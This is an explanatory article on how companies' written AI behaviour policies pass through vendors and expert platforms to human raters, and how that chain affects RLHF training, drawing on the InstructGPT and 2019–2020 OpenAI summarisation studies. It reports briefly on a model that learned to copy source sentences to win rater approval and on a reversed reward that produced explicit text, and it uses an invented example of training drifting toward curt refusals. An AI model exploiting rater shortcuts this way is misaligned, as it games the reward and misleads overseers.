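# In-house and domain-expert raters: whether a shorter chain preserves what AI behaviour policies mean

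## How written behaviour rules reach the people who rate answers

Companies that build AI chatbots write rules for how their models should answer, such as when to refuse, how to handle medical questions and what tone to take with an angry user. A set of these rules is a behaviour policy, which may be called a model specification, constitution or content standards. To train a model on a policy, companies rely on raters, people who compare, score, correct or write model answers. For years they found most raters through crowd vendors, which supply many mostly generalist workers and often subcontract part of the work. Many companies now employ raters themselves, or hire doctors, lawyers and programmers through expert platforms such as Surge and Mercor, which recruit people with professional or academic qualifications as contract workers.

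When a company moves to in-house or domain-expert raters, fewer people may stand between the people who wrote a rule and the rater, and the rater may know more about the subject. Either change could help preserve policy intent, meaning what a rule's writers wanted it to achieve, including in cases its wording does not settle. Either could also reduce the breadth, independence or scale of the company's rating work.

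A policy needs raters because even a long one leaves open most of the situations users bring to a model. Reuters obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defines acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who build and train the company's products (Willison, 2025, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the first public draft of that company's policy, was similarly meant to guide researchers and data labelers. Parts of it came from documents the company had already used in training, so the public policy was partly derived from rater instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instead consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, but someone still has to judge whether the model followed them. A rule may require a supportive answer, for example, which people can recognise even though nobody has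 written a complete test for it.

### From one comparison to a tuned model

In an invented example, a company's policy team writes that the model should stay engaged with a person in distress without giving information that helps self-harm, because a sudden refusal can leave such a person more alone. A user then writes that he no longer sees the point of going on. Answer A responds to what he wrote, asks whether he is safe tonight, mentions a crisis line and keeps the conversation open. Answer B says the model cannot discuss this topic and gives a hotline number. The policy team would choose A, but the rater chooses B because the rater's instructions have been shortened to "refuse and give a hotline".

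The training method determines what happens to that choice. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Raters then ranked four to nine machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

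From the pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Its training rests on an assumption about how numbers relate to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If both answers have the same reward, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50 percent. If A's reward is two points higher, it is about 88 percent. For every pair, the training procedure computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, and adjusts the model to reduce this loss. When A starts two points ahead and the rater picks A, the loss is about 0.13 and the model hardly changes. If the rater picks B instead, the loss is about 2.1, and the adjustment raises B's reward and lowers A's. A single choice has little effect, but a few thousand from raters with the same instruction will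 train the reward model to give high rewards to refusals as answers to despair.

In the last stage, the chatbot answers new prompts, about 31,000 in this case, and no person reviews the answers. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the version trained to imitate the raters' own writing. Some later methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, so they still need a source of comparisons.

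The reward model receives the prompt, the answers and the choice, but not the rule, so it cannot distinguish a rater who thought B was kinder from one who was following a bad summary. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves. They also split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4 percent on the raters in the training data to 69.6 percent on those left out, so most of what the reward models had learned was common to the whole team. The test does not show whether the team shared it because the instructions were good or because everyone had read the same ones.

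### What can change along the chain

The rater in the invented example never saw the policy. It had first passed through several intermediaries, meaning organisations or managers between the policy's author and the rater. A typical chain runs from the policy author to the company's own data team, then to a main vendor, a subcontractor, a reviewer and the rater. Google has used something close to this. It contracts with GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that employed about 1,400 raters in 2025 and had brought in staffing agencies to find more, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). Such outsourcing is widespread. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) counted 17 major firms across 43 African countries, working mainly for North American and European clients.

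The data team has to turn a rule into a task. Suppose the policy on distress fills a page, and half of that page explains the reasons for the rule. The team keeps the instructions, cuts the reasons because a rater with a queue of answers needs something short, and adds boxes to tick. Meaning can be lost at this step even without a vendor. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower yes-or-no items, including whether an answer encouraged, or failed to discourage, violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm. Answer B would probably pass that item as easily as answer A.

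The main vendor writes the training material, which conveys much of its meaning through examples. Clear-cut examples are the easiest to produce. For the distress rule, the vendor picks a user who asks outright for a method and shows a good answer that declines and gives a hotline. Raters then apply the same pattern to users who never asked for a method. Vendors may also have their own rules. Futurism, citing the magazine *Inc.*, described Surge AI's safety guidelines for contractors it hires through a subsidiary, which have sections on medical advice, hate speech and violence. A rater working from such a document cannot easily tell which lines come from the AI company and which from the vendor.

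Subcontracting adds differences in language and setting between the people who write the rules and those who apply them. The closest description comes from image labelling, in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, a 2020 study that drew on fieldwork at annotation firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia. In Sofia, the founder explained a client's instructions in English, and a project manager who was himself an annotator translated them into Arabic for colleagues with little English. An intern at the firm told the researchers that staff lacked the vocabulary to convey the nuances of categories like race and gender. A phrase such as "stay engaged" could lose nuance in the same way. Even a faithful translation may not fit the setting. Pidoux and colleagues point out that content moderators in Africa work with guidelines designed for Anglo-Saxon contexts, which take no account of the moderators' own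 social and linguistic realities.

The reviewer turns the rule into a score, so quality staff need features that two people will check in the same way. A hotline number qualifies but warmth does not, so the number goes on the checklist and the invented rule reaches the rater as "refuse and give a hotline." Accuracy targets can strengthen this effect. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expected content moderators to maintain 97 percent accuracy while it forbade them to ask each other too many questions. Pay can also contribute. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) warns that a price per item may encourage speed, whereas a flat rate with quality metrics may encourage better work.

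Raters' questions go back up the chain, and many never reach the person who wrote the rule. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, a reviewer in Buenos Aires described asking her team leader, who asked quality assurance, who asked the client's contact person. At the Indian firm in *Making Data Work Count* (2023), managers, rather than annotators, raised clarifications with clients. Anyone along the chain can answer from their own understanding, so the rule's writer hears only the questions that nobody below could settle. Some questions are never asked at all, so silence from raters is weak evidence that they have understood. In one Sofia project, annotators sorted photographed faces by age, sex and ethnicity. The visiting researcher thought the task was far from obvious, but the project manager recalled that nobody had asked him anything.

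Intermediaries also correct misunderstandings. In Sofia the project manager called annotators into the office when their labels diverged, and the founder stressed the importance of these "alignment meetings". *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes training a chatbot with the help of an outside data firm. The researchers learned from early talks with the annotation team that crowdworkers might struggle to judge separate dimensions of an answer in isolation, so they wrote two guides. The firm assembled about 200 candidates, of whom 70 passed the assessment, and its quality team checked each batch first. The number of intermediaries is therefore only a rough guide to how much meaning gets lost. It matters more whether raters learn the reasons for the rules and their questions get back to the people who wrote them.

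The 2019 fieldwork on image labelling shows how a rule can change but does not measure how often it does. There is less evidence on chatbots because companies disclose so little. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of published training methods, found that Meta described its screening tests for people who write example answers but did not make clear whether people who compare answers took the same tests, or how many raters it used.

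The usual checks can miss the damage. One is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same judgement. Raters who all follow the same five-word instruction will agree almost perfectly. Another is the gold label, an answer fixed in advance to test raters. If the vendor bases its gold labels on its own summary, a rater who picks answer A is marked wrong. Gold labels written by the policy's authors would expose the problem if they included cases like this one.

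### The length of the chain and the knowledge of the rater

How many hands a rule passes through and how qualified the rater is are separate matters, and they combine in four ways.

The familiar crowd arrangement combines a long chain with generalist raters. The rater in the example has neither the authors' reasons nor the clinical background to suspect that the summary is wrong.

A short chain can also connect rule writers to generalist raters. OpenAI's InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling firm Scale AI. The researchers who wrote the instructions answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. This is direct contact, in which the people who write the rules train raters, answer their questions and review their work. It does not depend on who pays the raters, and employees of the company may not have it.

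Long chains can employ highly educated people too. GlobalLogic's "super raters" usually hold master's or doctoral degrees and, by Fraizer's account, earn $20 or more an hour for the same kind of work that generalists do for $16 or more. A psychologist in that position might know that answer B is poor practice but still need to protect their own score. A degree also helps only with answers that fit the rater's knowledge. GlobalLogic once told raters to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics, but later told them not to skip prompts that need specialised knowledge, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Android Authority.

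The remaining combination is a specialist in regular contact with the policy team. A crisis counsellor in this position, for example, can ask what "stay engaged" was meant to achieve and explain what tends to happen after a refusal. Companies that replace a crowd vendor with in-house professionals change both the raters' expertise and their contact with the policy team, so an improvement in ratings alone will not show which change caused it.

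### Three roles for a rater

Whether the counsellor should follow the policy team or correct it depends on her role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers have no reason to defer to a rater who gets one wrong. In the evidence model, raters supply knowledge the designers lack, which may be about facts, such as the safe dose of a drug, or about a community's preferences, such as what its members find offensive. In the authority model, raters help decide how the system should behave because of whom they represent. A lone annotator lacks this authority, but Coyne thinks a group could have it if it were a random or representative sample of the population and the company agreed to be bound by its decisions.

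Each role calls for a different way of running the work.

| Role | Selecting raters | Instructing them | Checking them | Combining their judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would; remove those who diverge too much | "Which best fits company policy?" | Designers' gold labels; agreement rates | A single verdict is usually enough; disagreement is noise |
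| Evidence about facts | People with expertise in the domain | Ask what is true, given what they know | Agreement rates | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about public preferences | A representative pool, or people who sense public views well | Ask what most people would think | Neither gold labels nor agreement rates | Keep the percentages, since the spread of opinion is the finding |
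| Authority | A random, representative sample | Ask what the system should be allowed to do | Neither gold labels nor agreement rates | Depends on arguments about fairness; majority rule is a starting point |

The column on checking matters most in practice. Low agreement among raters is a warning if they are meant to share a standard, but it is expected if they are meant to represent a divided public. In the second case, a company that removes the outliers discards views it set out to collect.

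Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent". Authority needs raters whose judgement is independent of the company. Extension works by reducing that independence. The company picks raters who agree with it, calibrates them (trains them on shared examples until their judgements match a reference), and overrides them when they stray. Suppose a company draws a random sample of citizens to decide how its model should treat people in distress, then coaches them until they answer as the policy team would. Their answers would reflect the policy team's opinion, but the company could claim public backing for them. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", because responsibility appears to pass to the raters while the company keeps control.

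One could object that the company might fix some limits and let the citizens decide within them, and Coyne's account allows this. He accepts that an authority's discretion may have limits, and he compares raters to the independent agencies that governments create to make decisions. The contradiction then holds for any single judgement, but a company can avoid it by assigning different judgements to different people. This is close to his main recommendation, to split rating into separate dimensions and give each its own process.

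Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, because extension aims at the designers' opinions and evidence aims at the facts. The exception is what Coyne calls nested content. If a policy team wants its model to withhold whatever would actually help someone self-harm, its preference depends on a fact the team may not know. The team should then choose raters who can judge that fact, such as toxicologists, and overruling them on it would defeat the team's purpose.

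Divided this way, the distress rule contains several questions. Whether a passage gives usable information about a method is a question of fact, and whether abrupt refusals do harm is largely one too. How warm the model should sound is closer to a question of style, where Coyne favours extension because the company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks. Whether a commercial chatbot should talk to suicidal people at all, and on what terms, looks more like the contested questions on which he wants public input. An instruction to pick the better answer combines all these questions. Coyne calls the likely result fragmentation, in which some raters guess at company policy, others consult their own values or those of their community, and the reward model learns from the mixture. He suggests that this partly explains the low agreement in published work. The explanation is plausible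 but untested, and he asks for experiments on how instructions change what raters do.

People who argue over who should rate answers draw on these roles, often without naming them. Those who favour direct contact see the rater as an extension of the policy team, who should judge as the team would, and talking to the team is the obvious way to learn how. Those who favour professionals see the rater as a source of evidence about facts, so a rater's disagreement with the team can be what the company is paying for. Those who want large and varied pools see raters either as an authority or as a source of evidence about public preferences. If raters depart from the policy team on a fifth of all items, the company cannot tell whether that figure is good or bad until it has decided which role it wanted them to play.

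## Where AI companies find raters in 2026

AI companies find raters in four main ways. They employ some, hire others as contractors whom they manage themselves, get professionals through expert platforms, and buy the rest of the work from crowd vendors. One company may use all four at once. This is the usual pattern, but individual contracts vary.

| Arrangement | Who recruits | Who instructs | Who checks | Who pays | Whom a rater can ask |
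|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | The AI company | Company staff | Company staff | The AI company | A manager, and the policy team if the company allows it |
| Contractors the company manages | The company, often through a marketplace | Company staff | Company staff | The company or the marketplace | The staff who run the project |
| Expert platform | The platform, often with an AI interviewer | Platform managers, from the client's request | Other contractors, platform staff and software | The platform | A team lead, if the project has one |
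| Crowd vendor | The vendor or a subcontractor | The vendor's trainers | The vendor's reviewers | The vendor or a subcontractor | A supervisor at the vendor |

An in-house pool keeps all of this inside one company. xAI has such a pool and calls its members tutors. A tutor can in principle ask the person who wrote a rule what it means, but a large company can have as many managers between the two as an outside vendor would. AI companies publish little about how these pools work, including their size and how often their members speak to the policy team. Some members may be hired through a platform such as Mercor, which began as a hiring service. Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, cites an unverified estimate that Mercor charges about 30 percent of first-year pay for a permanent placement.

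OpenAI's InstructGPT team managed about 40 contractors itself and shared a chat room with them. The case is well documented, but it dates from 2022, and it is unclear how common the arrangement still is. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) relayed reports that OpenAI was working with Juilliard music students, to teach a model to compose, and with former investment bankers. A company can work with such people directly or through a platform, so these reports do not establish who instructs them. Some arrangements are mixed. According to Contrary Research, some Mercor projects require contractors to set up a secure login for client tools such as Slack. Mercor then recruits and pays the contractors, while the client's own staff may be available to answer their questions.

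On an ordinary project, the platform's managers turn the client's request into tasks. Most of the platforms started in recruitment. Handshake ran a job network for students, and Turing and micro1 placed software engineers, before AI companies sought out the people registered with them. Surge sold labelled data from the start. Raters sign on as independent contractors, so a platform can add or drop thousands of them within days.

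Crowd vendors such as GlobalLogic, which works for Google, still do part of the work, but others have shrunk. The market value of Appen, an Australian firm that earned 80 percent of its revenue from five technology companies, fell from more than $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million in late 2025, according to *Feeding the machine*, a feature in The Verge. Scale AI, which grew by organising hundreds of thousands of people to label data, has started a separate programme for scientists and engineers.

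Expert platforms also take on crowd work. In *你可能會是下個目標*, a repost of a New York Magazine feature, Dzieza (2026) describes a Mercor project for Meta in which about 5,000 people tagged the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour. One was a graphic designer and illustrator whose training had little to do with the task. A company that buys from an expert platform may therefore get generalist work, or experts working outside their field.

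### Which companies use which suppliers

According to Contrary Research, OpenAI has bought from Surge since 2021 and from Turing since 2022, and Anthropic has bought from Surge since 2022. Both are also clients of Mercor. Google's contract with Surge grew to more than $100 million a year, on top of its work with GlobalLogic. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024 and bought 49 percent of Scale in June 2025. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Meta later suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach at Mercor.

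xAI has bought from Scale as well as employing tutors. Accounts differ on what happened after Meta's purchase. Contrary Research lists xAI, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as having ended their contracts with Scale, but Scale's interim chief executive said in September 2025 that it was still working with all four. *Feeding the machine* reconciles the two accounts by describing major customers as having come back "at least in some capacity".

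These contracts show what the companies spend money on, but the companies do not disclose how they divide the work of rating responses against behaviour rules. An outsider cannot tell, for example, what share of the ratings on self-harm comes from employees, psychologists on a platform or generalists at a vendor. Much of the work that platforms advertise concerns professional competence, such as whether a financial model is correct, and is only loosely related to a behaviour policy.

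AI developers use several suppliers at once, so a single rule may pass through several chains, each with its own training material, and raters may end up applying different versions of it. The same person may also rate for rival companies in turn, under different rules. The list of possible clients is growing. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor hopes to win Chinese AI developers too.

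### Revenue and pay

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. The Information reported the figure from a financial document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarised the report in Chinese. About 91 percent of the money came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Roughly two-thirds of revenue went to contractors. Gross margin was about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and Mercor expects 46 percent in 2027 and 56 percent in 2030. At a 56 percent margin, less than half of what clients pay would reach the contractors. In July 2026 Mercor was planning to raise $500 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025.

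Surge discloses less, and the latest annual revenue that Contrary Research gives for it is from 2024.

| Supplier | Started as | Latest revenue figure | People on its books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Recruiter of software engineers | $614 million in the first half of 2026; about $2 billion annualised in June | About 30,000 active each week |
| Surge | Data labelling firm | $1.2 billion in 2024 | More than 1 million |
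| Handshake | Job network for students | $1 billion annualised in 2026 | Network of 18 million students and alumni |
| Scale AI | Data labelling firm | $870 million in 2024 | More than 700,000 graduates, by its own count |
| micro1 | Recruiter of software engineers | $500 million annualised in August 2026 | No figure |
| Turing | Recruiter of software engineers | About $300 million annualised | More than 3 million developers |

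The rows are only roughly comparable. An annualised figure projects recent revenue over a whole year, and for Mercor, Handshake and micro1 it includes money they pass on to contractors. Most of the headcounts include people who have a profile but may never have rated anything.

Pay varies widely within a single platform. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's listings in January 2026 ran from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and that the company claimed an average of $86. El Cronista, an Argentine newspaper, later gave an average of about $90, with generalists barely reaching the minimum wage and some doctors and programmers earning $250 or $300. The highest figure comes from the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Surge hires through a subsidiary called Data Annotation, which in August 2026 advertised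 $25 to $50 for generalists and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance. Even its generalist rates are above the roughly $16 to $20 that GlobalLogic's raters reported.

Highly paid raters may still spend little time with a client's rules. Two-thirds of Mercor's half-year revenue, about $410 million, would pay for some 4.5 million hours at $90 an hour. That is roughly six hours a week for each of the 30,000 professionals who, by Mercor's count, work on the platform in a given week. A full-time employee works almost seven times as many hours. The estimate is crude, and some contractors work far longer days, but it suggests that many raters get little practice with any one set of instructions.

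### One project from interview to delivery

The woman Dzieza calls Katya had moved from freelance journalism to content marketing and could not find work. She answered a LinkedIn post from Crossing Hurdles, a company that offered copywriting jobs from $45 an hour and sent her on to Mercor. There, an AI system named Melvin interviewed her by video and asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her a job if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer.

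Mercor then added her to a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already working. Each wrote a prompt that a user might send to a chatbot, the ideal answer, and a rubric, a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. A task took several hours. Other contractors reviewed the finished work. Managers called the customer "the client" and didn't tell Katya its name or the project's purpose. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled.

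The offer for her next job arrived on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes after she signed. The work was closer to applying a behaviour policy. She rated conversations between chatbots and what seemed to be real users, many apparently practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She judged, among other things, how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. People who do similar work on ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models see sensitive personal information, according to leaked documents reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026).

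A steadier project shows how platforms divide the work. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, told El Cronista that her Mercor team of 40 uses fictional cases to write instructions for an AI model. One task asks for the developmental history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan, and includes interview notes, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds information about the process. Kozak thinks hundreds of people work on the project. She worries that AI could overlook cultural differences, and thinks this makes her training more valuable. But if she builds that concern into a task, someone on another team decides whether the answer addresses it. That person may be equally skilled, but depends on what she managed to write down.

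Less time per task makes this harder. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose while time limits and pay fell. On her third project, Katya had to find prompts that the model would fail as well as write rubrics, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. A retail specialist's limit dropped from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. Chris, a television writer, was so afraid of dismissal that he switched off the monitoring software while he read his instructions so that he would appear to work faster, which meant he read them unpaid. Raters in that position have a strong reason to skim their instructions, and can most easily skip the pages that explain why a rule exists.

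Raters who did not understand something often had nobody to ask. When Chris looked for guidance on Slack, a manager might reply with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment". A communications specialist on an unnamed platform told Bianet, a Turkish news site, that team leads rarely answered questions about changing guidelines, and that some had put "No DMs!" in their profiles. The worst case was the Meta project, which Mercor ended in November 2025, inviting the workers to an identical project at $16 an hour with no team leads. Mercor had deleted the help and support channels and blocked private messages. Workers filled the two remaining channels with questions, such as whether they had to repeat their assessments, but nobody in charge was there to answer.

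The interruptions come partly from the way AI companies develop models. People in the industry described the cycle to Dzieza. A company finds that its model is weak in chemistry and orders data from chemists, then pauses the job to see whether the first batch helped. When the work resumes, the company may want slightly different data, which takes longer to produce. The platform's cost estimate is now wrong, so the platform cuts pay or asks people to work faster. A senior employee at one large supplier said that clients don't tell suppliers their plans, and that suppliers then don't tell their workers. These interruptions may break up a group of raters just as its members have learned what the client means by its policy.

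These accounts come from a small group of just over 30 workers whom Dzieza interviewed, and people with complaints are more likely to talk to a reporter. Workers who joined Mercor during its early recruiting drive also recalled good treatment and human supervisors who took questions. But workers on different platforms made similar complaints, and Mercor did not dispute the interruptions. Its spokesperson said that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many of the complaints came from people who expected something more like a full-time job.

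### How the platforms check quality

Platforms say they control quality mainly by selecting raters carefully and then testing them. At Mercor, an AI agent conducts a 20-minute video interview tailored to the candidate's field, which candidates may retake up to three times. Some roles add a written exercise analysing an AI system's answers. Results carry over to similar projects, so a physician who has passed an assessment of diagnostic reasoning need not repeat it. Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 percent of applicants, according to Bianet. Surge's subsidiary gives applicants a test that resembles the job, then monitors their work through hidden quizzes, manual review and software that analyses performance.

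Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, argues that rivals are "body shops" that substitute headcount for quality. The company's best-known evidence is its 2022 review of GoEmotions, a Google dataset that sorts Reddit comments by emotion. Google had used workers in India, and Surge staff who knew American internet culture judged 30 percent of the labels to be seriously wrong. For example, the workers had labelled the sarcastic comment "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as "love". Surge was advertising its own services and supplied the judges, so the 30 percent figure calls for caution, but the individual errors are easy to recognise. The original workers were unfamiliar with the people who wrote the comments. A doctorate would not have changed that, and a shorter chain would have helped only if someone in it had explained the jokes.

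Selection can establish that a psychologist knows psychology, but she has to learn on the project how a particular client wants its model to treat a person in distress. Hidden quizzes could test whether she has learned this, but only if someone who understood the policy's intent wrote the answers, as with any gold label.

Pressure can also lead contractors to evade the checks. Suppliers forbid them to use AI, because clients are paying for human expertise, and use monitoring software partly to enforce the ban. The retail specialist with the shrinking time limit turned the software off and asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to write a prompt that they would fail. She then had another chatbot make the text sound more human. The client therefore didn't get her own judgement, even though she was qualified.

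### Whether platforms remove intermediaries

Mercor removed one company from the chain. In early 2024 Scale AI asked it for 1,200 software engineers, whose work passed through two suppliers before reaching an AI developer. When the engineers complained of missed pay at Scale, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, decided to "cut out the middleman", in the words of *Feeding the machine*. Surge pitches directly to its clients' data scientists, and its Google contract began with a two-hour call with a researcher. A platform that hears from the client's researchers is more likely to understand a request than a subcontractor who receives it third-hand.

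Inside the platform, though, managers take the place of the missing company. Lindsay, the graphic designer on the Meta project, described team leads, project managers, senior project managers and another rank above them. Experienced professionals complained that these managers gave contradictory instructions and barely understood the fields they supervised. Managers are also few. El Cronista puts Mercor's full-time staff at about 300, mostly engineers and project managers, or one employee for every hundred people working on the platform in a week. Former employees told Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* that the company constantly restructured teams and dismissed scores of staff without notice. Mercor answered that it bases such decisions on performance and on business and customer needs. A manager who had learned what a client meant by a rule could therefore be moved or dismissed before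 a rater asked about it.

Secrecy creates a further barrier, which the InstructGPT contractors did not face. Raters who do not know who the client is cannot look up its published policy. If the distress rule from the earlier example reached a psychologist as "refuse and give a hotline", she could not compare it with OpenAI's public *Model Spec*, because she would not know whether OpenAI had written the rule. Contracts forbid raters who discover the client's name from telling even their colleagues.

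On this evidence, a platform such as Mercor mostly replaces other intermediaries with its own. It can eliminate a subcontractor, but it puts its own managers between the client and the rater. The rater gets closer to the policy's author only if the client allows it, for instance by admitting contractors to the client's Slack. The evidence is thinner for Surge and the smaller platforms, and practice probably varies between projects.

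Higher pay does not reliably bring better contact either. Bianet reports that Yandex, the Russian search company, pays its experts much less than Mercor does but has a reputation for stability and strong team leaders. Deniz, a consultant there, spent two years on a team of 30 that built up a lot of trust with its leaders. Then they all learned by email that the project was over.

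## The case for direct contact between rule writers and raters

Raters on expert platforms often have nobody to ask when a rule is unclear. People who favour direct contact consider this a bigger problem than who employs the rater or what the rater studied. They argue that no author writes down everything a rule is for, and that raters learn the rest by talking with the author. When a rater brings up a case the author did not foresee, the author can decide it and explain why, and the rater can then judge similar cases alone. They cannot have this exchange when the rules reach the rater as a document passed through three companies.

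### How loss could build up along a chain

The worry about long chains fits in one line of arithmetic. Suppose each handover preserves a share a of the intent that reaches it. After n handovers, what remains is

share kept = a^n

If each handover keeps 90 percent of the intent (a = 0.9), two handovers keep 81 percent and five keep 59 percent. This much can be lost even if no intermediary is careless.

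One way to measure the share of intent that reaches a rater is to count how often the rater picks the same answer as the rule's author, using pairs of answers on which the author has a settled view. A rater who only guesses will match the author half the time. If 59 percent of the intent reaches the rater and the rater guesses on the rest, the two will agree on about 80 percent of pairs, which a manager might take as a sign that the chain is working well.

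Real chains often break the model's assumptions. Handovers differ in quality, and two bad ones that each keep 60 percent of the meaning leave only 36 percent, less than five good ones do. Losses can also overlap, because a vendor cannot cut the reasons for a rule if the AI company's data team already has. The most doubtful assumption is that meaning can only be lost. The image-labelling firms described earlier sent some questions back up the chain and held meetings to settle disagreements.

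If such questions and meetings recover a share c of what each handover loses, each handover keeps a + c(1 − a). With a at 0.9 and c at one half, that is 95 percent. Five handovers then keep 77 percent, close to the 81 percent that two handovers keep without correction. Two handovers with the same correction keep about 90 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a company unable to shorten its chain could gain nearly as much by letting people send questions back up it as it would by shortening it.

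### OpenAI's summaries in 2019

Two OpenAI studies that preceded InstructGPT provide the best-known evidence on direct contact. Both studies trained models on people's choices between summaries, and they shared six authors. Between the two studies, the team changed how it dealt with its raters.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) sent the rating work to Scale AI through its software interface. They supplied short instructions and about 100 comparisons with their own judgements. Raters read a Reddit post or news article with four machine-written summaries and picked the best. According to the instructions, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one contained information that did not appear in the text.

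Scale first taught the task to a small group of trusted raters. It then used items on which several of them agreed to test the freelancers who did most of the work. Freelancers who did badly lost access to the task. Scale sometimes checked quality against a few labels from the researchers, but most of its gold labels came from the trusted group. If that group had misread the instructions, the test would have favoured freelancers who misread them in the same way. The test also left out every item on which the trusted raters disagreed, which is where an unclear instruction is most likely to cause trouble.

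The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its output to summaries written by people for 96 percent of the Reddit posts. They even preferred the first three sentences of a post to the human summary 97 percent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that what the raters were judging did not match the quality they wanted the model to learn. They suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying because this is quick.

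Yet the raters had not broken any rule. The instructions required them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 of the model's Reddit summaries, they found 26 accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. The researchers cared whether the model copied but had left this out of the instructions, perhaps because they had not yet seen a model do it. Relaying the instructions more carefully would not have helped, because the preference was not in them. A rater who could have asked the researchers whether copying was acceptable might have exposed the gap in the first week.

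Another mishap in the same project shows the value of giving raters a way to alert researchers. In a separate task, raters chose cheerful continuations of stories, with instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low. A programming error then reversed the reward, so the model learned to write explicit text even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism that would let any rater halt a training run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets workers stop a production line.

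### What the team changed in 2020

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out to remove the mismatch. They still recruited raters through outside suppliers (Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge), but the researchers now trained and instructed the raters and checked their work themselves.

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters to do the same and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. For a related scoring task, they added a list of frequently asked questions based on what the first raters had asked. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

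Contact continued after training. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, argue about hard cases with each other and attend office hours, and some had video calls with researchers about disagreements. Between 10 and 20 percent of each rater's questions came from a common pool, so the team could find disagreements and show them to the people involved. The researchers also occasionally did the task themselves to measure agreement, and they fired the weakest raters.

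The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. They gave no fixed rule for trading them off and told raters they would learn this through practice and feedback. That advice would be nearly useless to raters at the end of a long chain, because it assumes that someone who knows what the rule writers want is there to give the feedback.

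Simple methods that copy sentences from Reddit posts did poorly with the 2020 raters, who did not share the 2019 raters' preference for copying. For news articles, raters still preferred the first three sentences to the human summary, but this time the researchers checked by hand and generally agreed with them. News writers usually put the main points first, so some of the 2019 raters' apparent failures may have been sensible judgements, and the researchers could have learned that from the raters too.

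### Agreement before and after

Both studies also measured how often people made the same choice.

| Study and task | Options | Agreement by chance | Two raters | Researcher and rater | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, cheerful story continuations | 4 | 25% | 38% | 44% | 62% |
| 2019, Reddit summaries | 4 | 25% | 46% | 38% | 61% |
| 2020, Reddit summaries, the subset researchers judged most | 2 | 50% | No figure | 77% | 73% |
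| 2020, Reddit summaries, all training comparisons | 2 | 50% | 72% | 73% | About 65% to 80%, depending on difficulty |

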